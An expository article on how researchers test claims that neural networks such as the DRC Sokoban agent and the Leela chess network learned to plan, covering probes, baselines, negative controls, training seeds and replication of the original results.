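# Negative controls, baselines and replication in claims that neural networks learned to plan

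## What a planning claim asserts and what could make it false

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by forming possible future courses of action and judging their consequences. Most programs that plan do so because a programmer wrote the procedure. A conventional chess engine searches through sequences of moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best one. Since 2019, several research groups have reported that neural networks without such a procedure learned to plan through training alone. These networks push boxes in the puzzle Sokoban, play chess or find paths through mazes.

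Researchers can't check a planning claim by reading the network as they would a program, because a trained network is a list of numbers, about a million in one of the Sokoban networks and 109 million in the chess network. They infer planning from indirect signs, each of which could also be explained without planning. Other experimental sciences handle this problem with controls, baselines and repetition, and the strength of the planning studies' evidence depends on how far they did the same. Whether a network plans matters for the study of learned optimization, because a network that searches through possible plans for those that score best would be a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses this term for a trained system that itself optimizes, possibly for a different objective from the one it was trained on.

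### Planning, look-ahead, search and heuristics

Sokoban is a puzzle on a small walled grid in which the player must push every box onto a target square. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and a player who rushes the first box to the nearest target can make the level unsolvable.

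A player could still solve many levels using heuristics, which are rules that pick an action from features of the current state without considering future ones, such as "push the box toward the closest free target". In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) give the example of a chess network that might play a knight fork, an attack on two pieces at once, only because forks tend to work when the pieces are arranged that way. Thousands of such rules in one large network could produce strong play, so heuristics are the standing alternative explanation for every planning claim. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ask whether their own Sokoban agent's behaviour is "merely a result of complex learned heuristics".

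Look-ahead, the weakest step beyond heuristics, means representing at least one future line of moves and using it to choose the current move. Jenner and colleagues claim only look-ahead for Leela, a strong chess network. They followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which would be search. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value.

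Bush and colleagues use a standard for planning that falls between the two. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. Definitions in reinforcement learning (training by reward) usually also require an explicit world model, a component that predicts what each action will do. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement because the agents they study are "model-free" and have no such component by design. The agent must still predict consequences, but it can do so in any way. They argue that this stays close to how classical AI and neuroscience use the word "planning", which seems fair, but leaving the method of prediction open makes the second condition much harder to test than the other two.

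Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions and do not require evaluation. A network "causally represents" its plan if a simple model can decode the plan from the network's internal state, and if changing that state changes both the plan and the behaviour to match. A commuter's route can meet this definition without any search. She can tell you the turn after next, and she would turn somewhere else if you persuaded her that the road was closed, yet she compared no routes this morning. So the claim "this network plans" can be true on one team's definition and unsupported on another's, given the same data.

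*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), the oldest of these studies, introduced the recurrent Sokoban network DRC. In it, Guez, Mirza and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behaviour rather than its inner workings. They proposed that a planner should generalize across a huge space of situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra thinking time. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that had learned from examples to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, just because it works differently inside. If not, then finding heuristics inside DRC would not refute the claim that it plans, and only bad behaviour could. The later claims are about the inside of the network, so internal evidence can refute them by showing that the network does not represent future moves, represents them without using them, or never revises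 them when they lead nowhere.

### Three kinds of evidence

The simplest sign of planning is better play with extra computation. Experimenters make the agent stand still for a few moves at the start of a level while its network keeps running ("thinking steps"), then count how many more levels it solves. A planner should benefit from the extra time, but so might a network of heuristics. In DRC, each pass of the main computation combines information from neighbouring squares, and only a coarse summary of the whole board travels faster, so a rule that depends on a distant wall may need several passes to give the right answer. The test also can't detect planning in a network without memory, which gives the same output every time it processes the same board and so can't benefit from waiting.

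A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one particular fact out of a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of a Sokoban board, whether a box will later leave that square and in which direction. If such a probe succeeds, the activations in some sense already contain the future pushes. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of that success. If nine in ten squares are labeled "never", a probe that always outputs "never" is 90% accurate but identifies no pushes. Its macro F1 is only about 0.19 out of 1. F1 combines precision (how many of the probe's positive predictions are right) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds), and macro F1 averages F1 over the classes, so each of the four directions counts as much as "never".

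Taufeeque and colleagues point out that reading a fact out of a network does not show that the network uses it. Experimenters therefore use interventions, in which they change the activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, edited the activations so that the "plan" read out by the probe followed the long route, and counted a success only when the agent solved the level that way. Jenner and colleagues copied activations from a slightly altered chess position into the original one and measured how much the network's confidence in the best move fell.

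These methods cover Bush and colleagues' three conditions unevenly. Probes provide evidence on whether plans exist, and interventions on whether plans guide action. There is less evidence on whether the network evaluates its plans, mostly examples of a plan changing after it runs into a problem. The benefit of extra time may also be evidence of evaluation, depending on how one interprets it.

### Rival explanations and the controls that answer them

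A positive result always has alternative explanations. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, a 2026 paper on networks that read brain recordings, states that each control targets one alternative explanation and should be interpreted only as evidence about that explanation. This rule carries over well to planning claims, for which five alternative explanations matter.

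**The probe did the work.** A probe is itself a trained model, and it may have worked out the future pushes from the board, with the activations merely passing the board along. *Excess Separability* (2026), which reviews this literature, notes that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. Accuracy therefore needs a baseline, the score that a simpler explanation would reach. Bush and colleagues gave the same kind of probe the raw board instead of the activations. Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights, an untrained-copy baseline, and got 15% where the real network gave 92%. A third option comes from John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who in 2019 proposed control tasks, in which the probe must learn randomly assigned labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

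selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Each baseline tests a different explanation for a probe's success. Probing the raw input tests whether the probe could compute the answer without the network. Probing an untrained copy of the network tests whether the architecture makes the answer available before any learning. Training the probe on random labels tests whether it can memorize.

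*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports comparing a trained network with untrained copies. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found "responses" to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The paper shows a similar problem in a language model with random weights, from which a simple probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews at better than chance. It recommends running every method on randomized copies too, and calls this a low bar. The number of copies matters because the smallest p-value the test can return with B copies is 1/(B+1). One copy can never give a p-value below 0.5, and getting below 0.05 takes at least 20. A gap as wide as Leela's hardly needs this test, but narrower gaps do. Even Leela's gap shows only that training put the information there, and a trained network that played by heuristics might hold it too.

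A large enough edit to a network's activations will change its behaviour whatever those activations represent, so the change may come from disturbance alone. The control is an edit of the same size, in the same place, in a random direction. Bush and colleagues ran it with vectors from randomly initialized probes. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which studies stopping a language model's reasoning early, applies a stricter rule than the usual comparison. It excludes any case where random edits alone move the output substantially, even if the aimed edit moves it far more. A strict definition of success also helps, because a random edit will make an agent move differently much more often than it will make the agent solve the level by a longer route. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks in which a second pathway compensates when an experimenter disables the first, so an edit without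 effect is weak evidence that the edited part does nothing.

A single training run may produce a planner by luck, because training starts from random weights and two runs of the same code can end in different networks. Checking for this requires several network seeds, meaning separate runs from separate random starts. Papers often report probe seeds instead, which are repeated fits of a probe to one finished network. Bush and colleagues' error bars come from five probes on one agent, so they don't measure variation between agents. Extra checkpoints from one run, which are copies of the network saved during training, do not add network seeds either. If only half of all runs produced a planner, a single run would show planning half the time, but five runs would all show it only about 3% of the time. In a later study of the DRC network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque,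 Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed one seed closely and then found the same structures in four other independently trained networks.

**The result may depend on one team's choices** of which levels to use, which facts to probe for and how large to make the edits. Reproduction, which means rerunning the same code or the same weights, can catch bugs and misreported numbers. Only replication, where others test for the finding again with newly trained networks or new methods, can show that it doesn't depend on the original network or method.

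Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and the research question from Bush and colleagues' paper, but not its findings. Du and Chung divided the paper into 11 findings, of which the agents recovered 8.33 on average. The agents did better on the findings from probing than on those about how plans form or about interventions, and they missed the claim that the player plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. Because the agents designed their own analyses, the result counts against the worry that only Bush's team could have found such things. However, the agents received a player that was already trained, so the study did not test whether the findings hold for other training runs. Chung is also an author of the original paper, and the research question asked how internal plans guide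 behaviour, which gave the agents a strong hint about what to look for.

A network may pass a test for planning only because any trained network would. For example, a probe might be able to read the next pushes from the activations of every network that plays Sokoban well, simply because a good player's next pushes are predictable. Comparisons with raw inputs, untrained copies and random edits don't rule this out. Ruling it out takes a negative control, a system that should fail the test. If the control passes, the test does not separate planners from non-planners. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), in which the language model Claude must tell from a small network's weights what the network does, states the principle that a correct answer means something only if a wrong one was possible and someone would have noticed it. That study included untrained networks and always offered "untrained"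 as a possible answer.

An untrained network is the easiest negative control to obtain, but also the weakest, because it cannot play at all. A better control plays well without planning, but it is hard to be sure that a network does this. Candidates include a network trained to copy a fixed rule that considers only the current board, or one too shallow for information to cross the grid.

A test for planning also needs a positive control, a system known to plan, which the test should detect. The results from Guez and colleagues show why. After a billion steps of training, three networks with a built-in planning structure solved 84%, 57% and 56% of the Sokoban test levels. A plain convolutional network solved 92%, and a ResNet, a feed-forward network with skip connections and no memory between moves, solved 96%. If the share of levels solved were the test of planning, the two networks without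 a planning structure would have ranked above the three with one.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on the negative control. Suppose that, before the test, a network is as likely to be a planner as not, and that planners pass 90% of the time. If non-planners pass 60% of the time, the chance that a network which passed is a planner is

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.60

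Passing this test raises the probability that a network plans from 50% to only 60%. If non-planners passed just 5% of the time, a pass would raise it to about 95%. Planners pass both tests equally often, so the difference comes entirely from how often non-planners pass.

| Non-planners that pass | Chance of a planner after a pass | Chance of a planner after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
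| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% |

Passing three weak tests, each of which a network that does not plan would pass 60% of the time, raises the chance that a planning claim is true to 77%, well below the chance after one pass on the strict test. The 77% figure also assumes that the tests err independently, and they do not when a team edits a network with the same vectors its probe learned.

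In practice, nobody knows how often non-planners pass the test. If every pass rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, a network's pass raises the probability that it plans from 50% to 64%. That probability becomes 73% if one non-planner is also tested and fails, 92% if ten are tested and all fail, and 57% if one is tested and passes.

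## The first Sokoban claim and its retraining from scratch

Researchers who wanted a neural network to plan had usually built part of the planning procedure into its design, for example by structuring it as a search tree. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind instead built a network from standard components, trained it by reward alone, and looked for behaviour expected of a planner. They claimed that it had learned to plan. Most later Sokoban studies use this network, DRC, so those studies depend on what the team compared it with and on whether anyone else could train it.

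### How DRC works

An LSTM is a recurrent layer that carries a memory from one step to the next and learns what to keep and what to overwrite. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory in a grid. In the Sokoban agent, the grid matches the board, so each square has its own memory values, with updates that depend on that square and its eight neighbours.

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. DRC(D,N) has D ConvLSTM layers and runs the whole stack N times per move. DRC(3,3), which did well on every task the team tried, has three layers with different weights and runs them three times, so it applies nine layers before each move. The top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer on the next pass. The network keeps its memory between moves, so it can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

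Nothing in this design proposes a move, predicts the resulting board or compares outcomes, but it may still be biased toward planning. Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023), in *Thinker*, train agents to plan with an explicit learned model of the game. They class DRC among the networks with a special architecture, and they think it leads in Sokoban because it has a "well-suited prior for the game". Their explanation is reasonable, since a programmer who wanted to spread information about routes across a board might well choose a grid of memory cells that update repeatedly from their neighbours. When Guez and colleagues replaced the grid with ordinary LSTM layers, the share of levels solved fell from 99% to 74%.

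Training was model-free. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. Two hundred copies of the agent played while a central learner adjusted the weights, making a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network had predicted. The levels came from a set of 900,000, each a 10×10 grid with four boxes.

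### The three behavioural signs

Guez and colleagues first looked for signs of planning in how well the agent generalized to unseen levels. Sokoban has too many layouts to memorize, and they argued that a simple network would struggle to predict accurately across all of them, while a planner can work out each new level as it plays. They also tested agents trained with four boxes on levels with up to seven. DRC(3,3) lost 3.5 points, and DRC(1,1), which has one layer and makes one pass, lost 18.5.

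An earlier DeepMind paper, *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017), reports the same test on I2A, an agent that plans by construction. I2A uses a learned model of the game to simulate a short run of moves for each possible first action, then uses the results to help choose its move. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, I2A fell 34 points, from 87% to 53%, and a standard model-free agent fell 37 points, from 60% to 23%. I2A kept a larger fraction of its score, but the two drops were nearly the same size in points, and DRC(3,3) beat both agents easily. I read a good result on this test as evidence of a robust strategy, which could be planning or something else.

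The second sign was learning from little data. The team trained agents on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels and measured the generalization gap, the difference between the shares of training levels and unseen test levels solved. With 10,000 levels the gap was 6.5% for DRC(3,3) and 33.5% for DRC(1,1). The team compared only these two DRCs, and the larger, DRC(3,3), does about three times as much computation. The team also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, and DRC(3,3) again generalized better, although the two made similar numbers of training errors on small sets. Since the same ranking appeared without learning from reward, the advantage may come from the architecture and be weak evidence that the network discovered a planning procedure.

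The third sign was that the trained DRC networks benefited from extra thinking time. With up to ten thinking steps, they solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A plain LSTM agent did not improve.

This test had the best control of the three, because it was also run on a different kind of network, an LSTM, which did not show the gain. The result shows that memory and extra time are not enough to produce the gain. It doesn't show that the gain requires planning, because nobody knew whether the LSTM agent planned, and the LSTM also lacked the grid that a slow-spreading heuristic would need. A better control would have had DRC's grid and a strategy known to involve no planning.

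*Thinker* comes close to providing the matching positive control. Its agent takes up to 19 imaginary steps in a learned model before each real move, so more computation means more planning. When Chung and colleagues varied the number of steps available to a trained agent, they found a significant gain from planning even at the end of training. The test can therefore detect planning in at least one system known to plan.

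### What the comparison table measured

Guez and colleagues also compared DRC with six other networks on unseen Sokoban levels from the ordinary, "unfiltered" set. Three had planning built into their structure. I2A simulates moves with a learned model, ATreeC arranges its computation as a small search tree, and VIN imitates value iteration, a classical method that computes how good each position is based on the positions reachable from it.

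| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | no | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | no | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | no | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | yes | 21% | 84% |
| 1D LSTM(3,3) | no | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | yes | 12% | 56% |

All three networks with planning structure finished behind the plain convolutional network (CNN), so the final scores do not track planning. The ranking was also quite different at 20 million steps. The ResNet was then behind the CNN, I2A and DRC, but it finished second.

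The low scores of the built-in planners don't show that planning structure is useless. VIN had about 62,500 parameters, while the CNN had roughly two million. VIN was designed to find paths across grids of obstacles. On 32×32 grids, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, while DRC solved 30% and a CNN 3%. After ten million steps, VIN solved 97%, DRC 99% and the CNN 90%. In Sokoban, a player must also reason about boxes that block one another, and VIN has no obvious way to represent that.

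The table mixes two ways of averaging. Most of the learning curves in the paper average five independent runs with identical settings. For VIN and ATreeC, the team tried many settings (102 combinations for VIN) and averaged the five best runs. Picking the best runs inflates a network's score, so DRC's true lead over these two is probably larger than the table suggests. Because of this selection, the VIN and ATreeC figures also don't show how much those networks vary from one run to the next.

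Weber and colleagues reported that I2A solved more than 90% of levels when it simulated 15 moves ahead, but Guez and colleagues got 84% when they reran it with 15 moves. They gave two explanations for the gap. The original agent saw newly generated levels throughout training, so it could not overfit, while theirs trained on a fixed set. The original also used a game model trained in advance, while theirs had to learn the model and the strategy together.

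The first explanation is only partly worked out. The appendix supports it with a test score of 88% for I2A, which contradicts the 84% in the table. If 88% is the score on training levels, overfitting accounts for about four of the missing points. Neither explanation covers a third difference, which is that Weber and colleagues averaged their learning curves over the top three agents unless they noted otherwise. The average of the best runs is higher than the average of all of them. Nobody has separated the three causes, so the 84% is best read as the score of one version of I2A.

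Weber and colleagues had also included a control that the DRC paper lacked. They built a "copy-model" agent, identical to I2A except that its model of the game returned the current board. It had the same number of learnable parameters and did the same amount of computation, but it could not look ahead, and it did far worse than I2A. Little else differs between the two agents, so the comparison isolates the effect of look-ahead. DRC has no separate planning part to remove, so nobody can run the same control on it.

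### The retraining

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, trained DRC again with their own code. They trained five seeds each of DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, for about two billion steps per run, and wrote that the replication "proved challenging". They extracted the original learning curves from the PDF of the 2019 paper and plotted them against their own. The curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the originals, but the curve for DRC(1,1) was not.

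They tuned their training settings on the ResNet and DRC(3,3), then used the same settings for all three networks. The only network that failed to match was the one they had not tuned on. The lack of tuning may fully explain the failure, but no experiment tested this.

Their training was also less stable, with large differences between seeds and strong oscillations over time, and they left the cause to future work. Several differences between the two setups could have contributed:

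- Guez and colleagues gave the network an 80×80 picture of the board, and FAR.AI used a 10×10 image with one pixel per square.
- The 2019 paper states a cost of 0.01 per step, and FAR.AI's agents paid 0.1. If neither figure is a misprint, the retrained agents had ten times as much reason to hurry.
- A training setting called λ, which controls how far the learning targets rely on rewards the agent actually received, was 0.97 in the original and 0.5 in the retraining.

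Part of the contrast could also come from the plots. Guez and colleagues smoothed each run over a window of five million steps before averaging, which hides short oscillations.

The parameter counts did not match either. The 2019 paper lists 2.04 million for DRC(3,3) and 52.6 million for the ResNet, while FAR.AI's versions have 1.29 million and 3.07 million. The original authors confirmed in private correspondence that the networks were comparable in size and that some of the printed numbers were typos. On the printed figures, DRC beat a network 26 times its size, which would make its design look very efficient. In the retraining, the ResNet was only 2.4 times as large.

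The next table shows the share of levels that one DRC(3,3) and one ResNet solved as training went on. The team picked these two networks for the main part of its paper, and the figures are not averages over the five seeds.

| Training steps | ResNet, unfiltered | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | ResNet, medium | DRC(3,3), medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
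| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

At one billion steps, the scores on the unfiltered levels are within a point of the original 96% and 99%, a good match for code written separately. The two networks score almost the same on those levels, so most of the difference between them appears on the medium set. There, DRC's lead shrank from 29 points to 17 as training continued, and the ResNet was still improving.

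Guez and colleagues made the medium set by training a DRC(1,1), wiping its memory at every step, and keeping only levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. The ResNet also has no memory between moves, so some of DRC's advantage on these levels may come from how they were selected. If so, the 17-point gap overstates how much better DRC is at hard levels in general.

Chung and colleagues had already trained their own DRC as a baseline for *Thinker*. Averaged over three seeds, it solved 68% of levels after 20 million steps, where the original solved 80%. By 50 million steps the scores were 92% and 93%. The retrained DRC therefore mainly learned more slowly, but this affects any comparison made early in training. At 20 million steps the Thinker agent solved 88%, 8 points more than the original DRC and 20 more than the retrained one. Chung and colleagues reported both baselines, so readers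 can see how much of Thinker's lead depends on which one is used.

### Thinking steps on the retrained network

The retraining reproduced the thinking-time result. Six extra steps at the start of a level raised the success rate of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the original 5%, and the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. DRC(1,1) also improved with extra steps, as it had in 2019, even though its learning curve did not match the original.

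Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels the agent could solve only with more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. On levels that it solved with six thinking steps but not with none, the agent without extra time put its first box on a target about four steps too early. With extra time, it placed the first three boxes later and the fourth one sooner. The extra thinking steps seem to let the agent consider the whole level instead of playing greedily.

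A slow heuristic could produce some of the same pattern. Levels with long solutions probably tend to have boxes, targets and walls that are further apart. The heuristic would take longest on these levels, and an agent that moved too early would be acting before it had finished. The delay in placing the first box is somewhat harder to explain this way, but it does not rule out a slow heuristic.

The team also tested whether DRC needs more thinking steps on levels where A*, a classical search program that finds shortest solutions, examines more positions. It should if DRC searches as A* does, but they found no such correlation. This is evidence against A*-like search, but not against search that uses a different rule for which positions to examine first.

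The gain from extra thinking steps depends on the stage of training. FAR.AI compared success with eight thinking steps and with none at many points during training. Most of the gain appeared within the first 70 million training steps, and it grew slightly until 200 million. It then held steady on the hardest levels and slowly declined on the medium ones. The team speculates that the network learned better heuristics for when to think. Testing only a fully trained network on medium levels would therefore show a smaller effect than testing an earlier checkpoint.

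FAR.AI also found that the agent takes extra steps that give it more time to compute. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it began without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) calls this pacing. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the early loops. The team also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, with three seeds for each penalty. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent in loops or standing still stayed about the same. This is good evidence that most of the loops serve to gain computation and are not mistakes, but it doesn't show what the agent computes.

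### What several network seeds buy

Reinforcement learning results have long been known to change with the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. This was one of 126 possible splits, so it shows what can happen with five seeds, not what usually happens. They also criticized papers that report only the best few runs, as the I2A paper did with its top three. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) adds that every paper Henderson and colleagues had reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and so did their own.

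Weber and colleagues gave I2A a deliberately poor model of Sokoban, and it ended up outperforming the I2A with the good model. They attributed this to random initialization but allowed that the noise in the poor model might have helped. With so few runs, they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Researchers usually report several runs as an average with a confidence interval. One popular version, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), puts the interval around the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. Such an interval measures the precision of the average rather than the variation between runs, and with enough runs it shrinks toward zero however much they vary.

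Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with a bell curve. Others were lopsided, and some had two peaks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, and the range within one standard deviation of the average did not include the failed runs' scores. These were movement tasks, and the scores measured performance, so the 30% does not carry over to planning in Sokoban. But a similar split is a concern there, because some training runs might produce planners and others good heuristics.

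For a planning claim, the useful question is how often training produces the effect. Suppose that it does so in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs all show it is pⁿ. The smallest p that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/n)

and this is the one-sided 95% lower bound on how often the effect occurs. The last column of the table takes the pendulum case, and gives the chance that every run would succeed even though 30% of all runs fail.

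| Runs, all showing the effect | Lower bound on how often it occurs | Chance of a clean record if 30% of runs lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 3 | 37% | 34% |
| 5 | 55% | 17% |
| 10 | 74% | 3% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.1% |

Finding the effect in one network shows that it is possible but gives almost no evidence of how common it is. Finding it in five out of five networks supports the claim that it happens in more than half of training runs. Supporting the claim that it happens in at least 95% of runs would take 59 successes in a row. That would require a lot of computing time, since one DRC run of 50 million steps took Chung and colleagues about two days on a workstation with two high-end graphics processors.

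The bound assumes that the researchers did not select the networks for having shown the effect. It also assumes that the runs are draws from a single training procedure, which is doubtful when they come from different teams with different settings.

Testing a network on more levels doesn't show whether its results hold for other networks. FAR.AI's medium set has 50,000 levels, so chance variation in which levels it contains changes a success rate of 77% by only about 0.2 points. The 4.7% gain from thinking steps is therefore real for the network they tested, but finding out how far it extends to others requires testing more networks. Similarly, a close analysis of one network, such as Taufeeque and colleagues' later study of the DRC(3,3) that FAR.AI had released, cannot by itself show how often training produces the internal structures it finds.

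The thinking-time gain has been measured on more networks than any other result about DRC. Guez and colleagues measured it on five, FAR.AI on the DRC(3,3) it chose, and Bush and colleagues on a DRC(3,3) they trained separately for 250 million steps. If all seven improved, the lower bound on the share of such networks that would show the gain is 65%. But Guez and colleagues report a single figure of about 5% for their DRC networks, which could come from equal gains in all five or large gains in two. The two later networks alone give a lower bound of 22%. The teams that trained them share an author.

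## Probes and interventions on the Sokoban agent, and what they were compared with

The thinking-time gain shows that DRC uses extra computation, but a slow heuristic could do the same. Bush and colleagues therefore examined the network's activations. They trained one DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels. They fitted probes to find future moves in its memory, tracked how those moves changed as the network computed, and edited them to see whether the agent took a different route. The probes and edits had controls, but the observations of changing plans mostly did not.

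### What the probes predict

DRC's memory holds 32 numbers for each board square in each of its three layers. The team guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would store facts about individual squares, and chose two to probe for. One set of probes predicts which side the agent will next enter a square from ("agent moves"). Another predicts which direction the agent will next push a box off it ("box pushes"). The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never, where "never" means that the event won't happen in the rest of the level.

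The team let the agent play 3,000 levels, then labeled every square at every moment according to what the agent went on to do. This gave 106,600 board positions for training the probes, and another 1,000 levels gave 25,700 for testing them.

The basic probe is linear. For each of the five labels, it computes a weighted sum of the 32 numbers stored for one square, then outputs the label with the highest sum. With only 160 weights and input from a single square, it can't trace a route across the board, so it can succeed only if the network has already brought the relevant information to that square.

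The team fitted each probe five times from different random starts and reported averages with standard deviations. For the probes on the network, the deviations in F1 never exceed 0.0015. They would be small for almost any network, because a linear probe of this kind has a single best solution and fits from different starts end up close to it. The error bars therefore show variation between fits of the probe, not between training runs of the agent. The paper's appendices add one network of each of several other kinds, including two DRCs of different shapes and a ResNet, but no second DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban.

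Averaging over networks is practical when training takes little compute. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) probes a six-layer transformer for hidden subgoals and averages each score over ten separately trained copies. For DRC, each extra run of 250 million steps would take about ten days at the speed of the *Thinker* experiments.

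### The raw-board baseline

The team's baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. The network receives the board as seven numbers per square, which encode whether the square is a wall, empty, a target, or occupied by a box or the agent. A one-square baseline probe therefore gets only that square's contents as input.

Plain accuracy would make this baseline look good, because most squares are labelled "never". The share, calculated from the published precision and recall figures, is about 80% for agent moves and about 90% for box pushes. On agent moves, the baseline is about 81% accurate and the probe on the network's third layer about 95%, so the probe would look like only a modest improvement.

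Macro F1 gives a different picture. The F1 scores below are for never, up, down, left and right, in that order:

probe on layer 3: (0.985 + 0.840 + 0.826 + 0.796 + 0.813) / 5 = 0.85

probe on the raw board: (0.905 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.226) / 5 = 0.23

The zeros arise because the baseline never outputs up, down or left. It sometimes outputs "right", and is correct 27% of those times. This precision is identical to four decimal places for agent moves and box pushes, probably because the baseline outputs "right" for squares that hold a box and "never" for the others. The agent pushes a box by stepping onto its square, so the two labels agree on those squares. A probe that detects only the presence of a box can't predict which way the box will go, and one fixed direction is right about a quarter of the time.

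The team also trained probes on the 3×3 block of squares around each target square. This barely improves the scores of the probes on the network, but it doubles the baseline's score. The table shows the macro F1 for each combination.

| Probe input | Agent moves, one square | Agent moves, 3×3 | Box pushes, one square | Box pushes, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
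| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

For agent moves at layer 3, the gap between network and baseline is 0.63 with one-square probes and 0.43 with 3×3 probes, so the choice of baseline changes the gap by almost a third. Both figures are valid, but the first alone would give too strong an impression. Du and Chung's checklist for grading AI agents, which is based on the paper's findings, requires probes to beat "an appropriate baseline" but doesn't specify which one.

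With 5×5 and 7×7 probes, the baseline again gained much more than the probes on the network. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores the facts about a square at that square's own position in memory, which is reasonable, since neighbouring positions add so little. The baseline's larger gains also mean that 0.43 is not the smallest gap one could report.

The baseline shows that the probe did not work out the plan itself. A linear probe on the board adds up a separate contribution from each square, but whether a box can get through a gap depends on several squares in combination, so even a 7×7 probe couldn't work out a route. The baseline is much less informative about whether the agent relies on heuristics. To test that, one could train a small non-linear network to predict the same labels from a limited window of the board, say 5×5. Its score would estimate how much of the agent's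 future behaviour a local rule could predict. If it reached 0.80, the figure of 0.85 would be weak evidence of anything beyond local rules.

### What an untrained copy would add

Probing a copy of DRC with random weights would test how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the architecture rather than from training. DRC mixes information across the board, so even with random weights the 32 numbers at one square depend on distant squares in complicated ways, and a linear probe might use them to predict things that it couldn't predict from the raw board. Comparing only with the raw board can't separate any such advantage from what the agent learned.

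In their paper, its appendices and their ICLR 2025 talk, Bush and colleagues do not report probes on an untrained copy of the agent, a control that Jenner and colleagues used for their chess network. This control would have taken little compute, since the copy needs no training.

The control needs care here because the labels depend on the agent's own behaviour. An untrained agent moves more or less aimlessly, so a probe might fail to predict its moves because they have no pattern. A fair control feeds the trained agent's games through the untrained copy and uses the probe to predict the trained agent's moves, so that only the weights differ. Given how wide the gap is, the untrained copy would probably score well below 0.85, but nobody has measured it.

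### A hypothesis that failed

The method also returned a negative result, which matters because a method that always found a plan would provide no evidence of planning. The team tested whether the agent plans by storing a list of its coming actions, such as left in one step, left in two steps and up in three. They trained probes to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead. Because an action isn't a fact about one square, each probe took in a layer's whole memory and had 10,240 weights. These probes did only slightly better than the same probes on the raw board, so the team concluded that the agent doesn't plan in this way.

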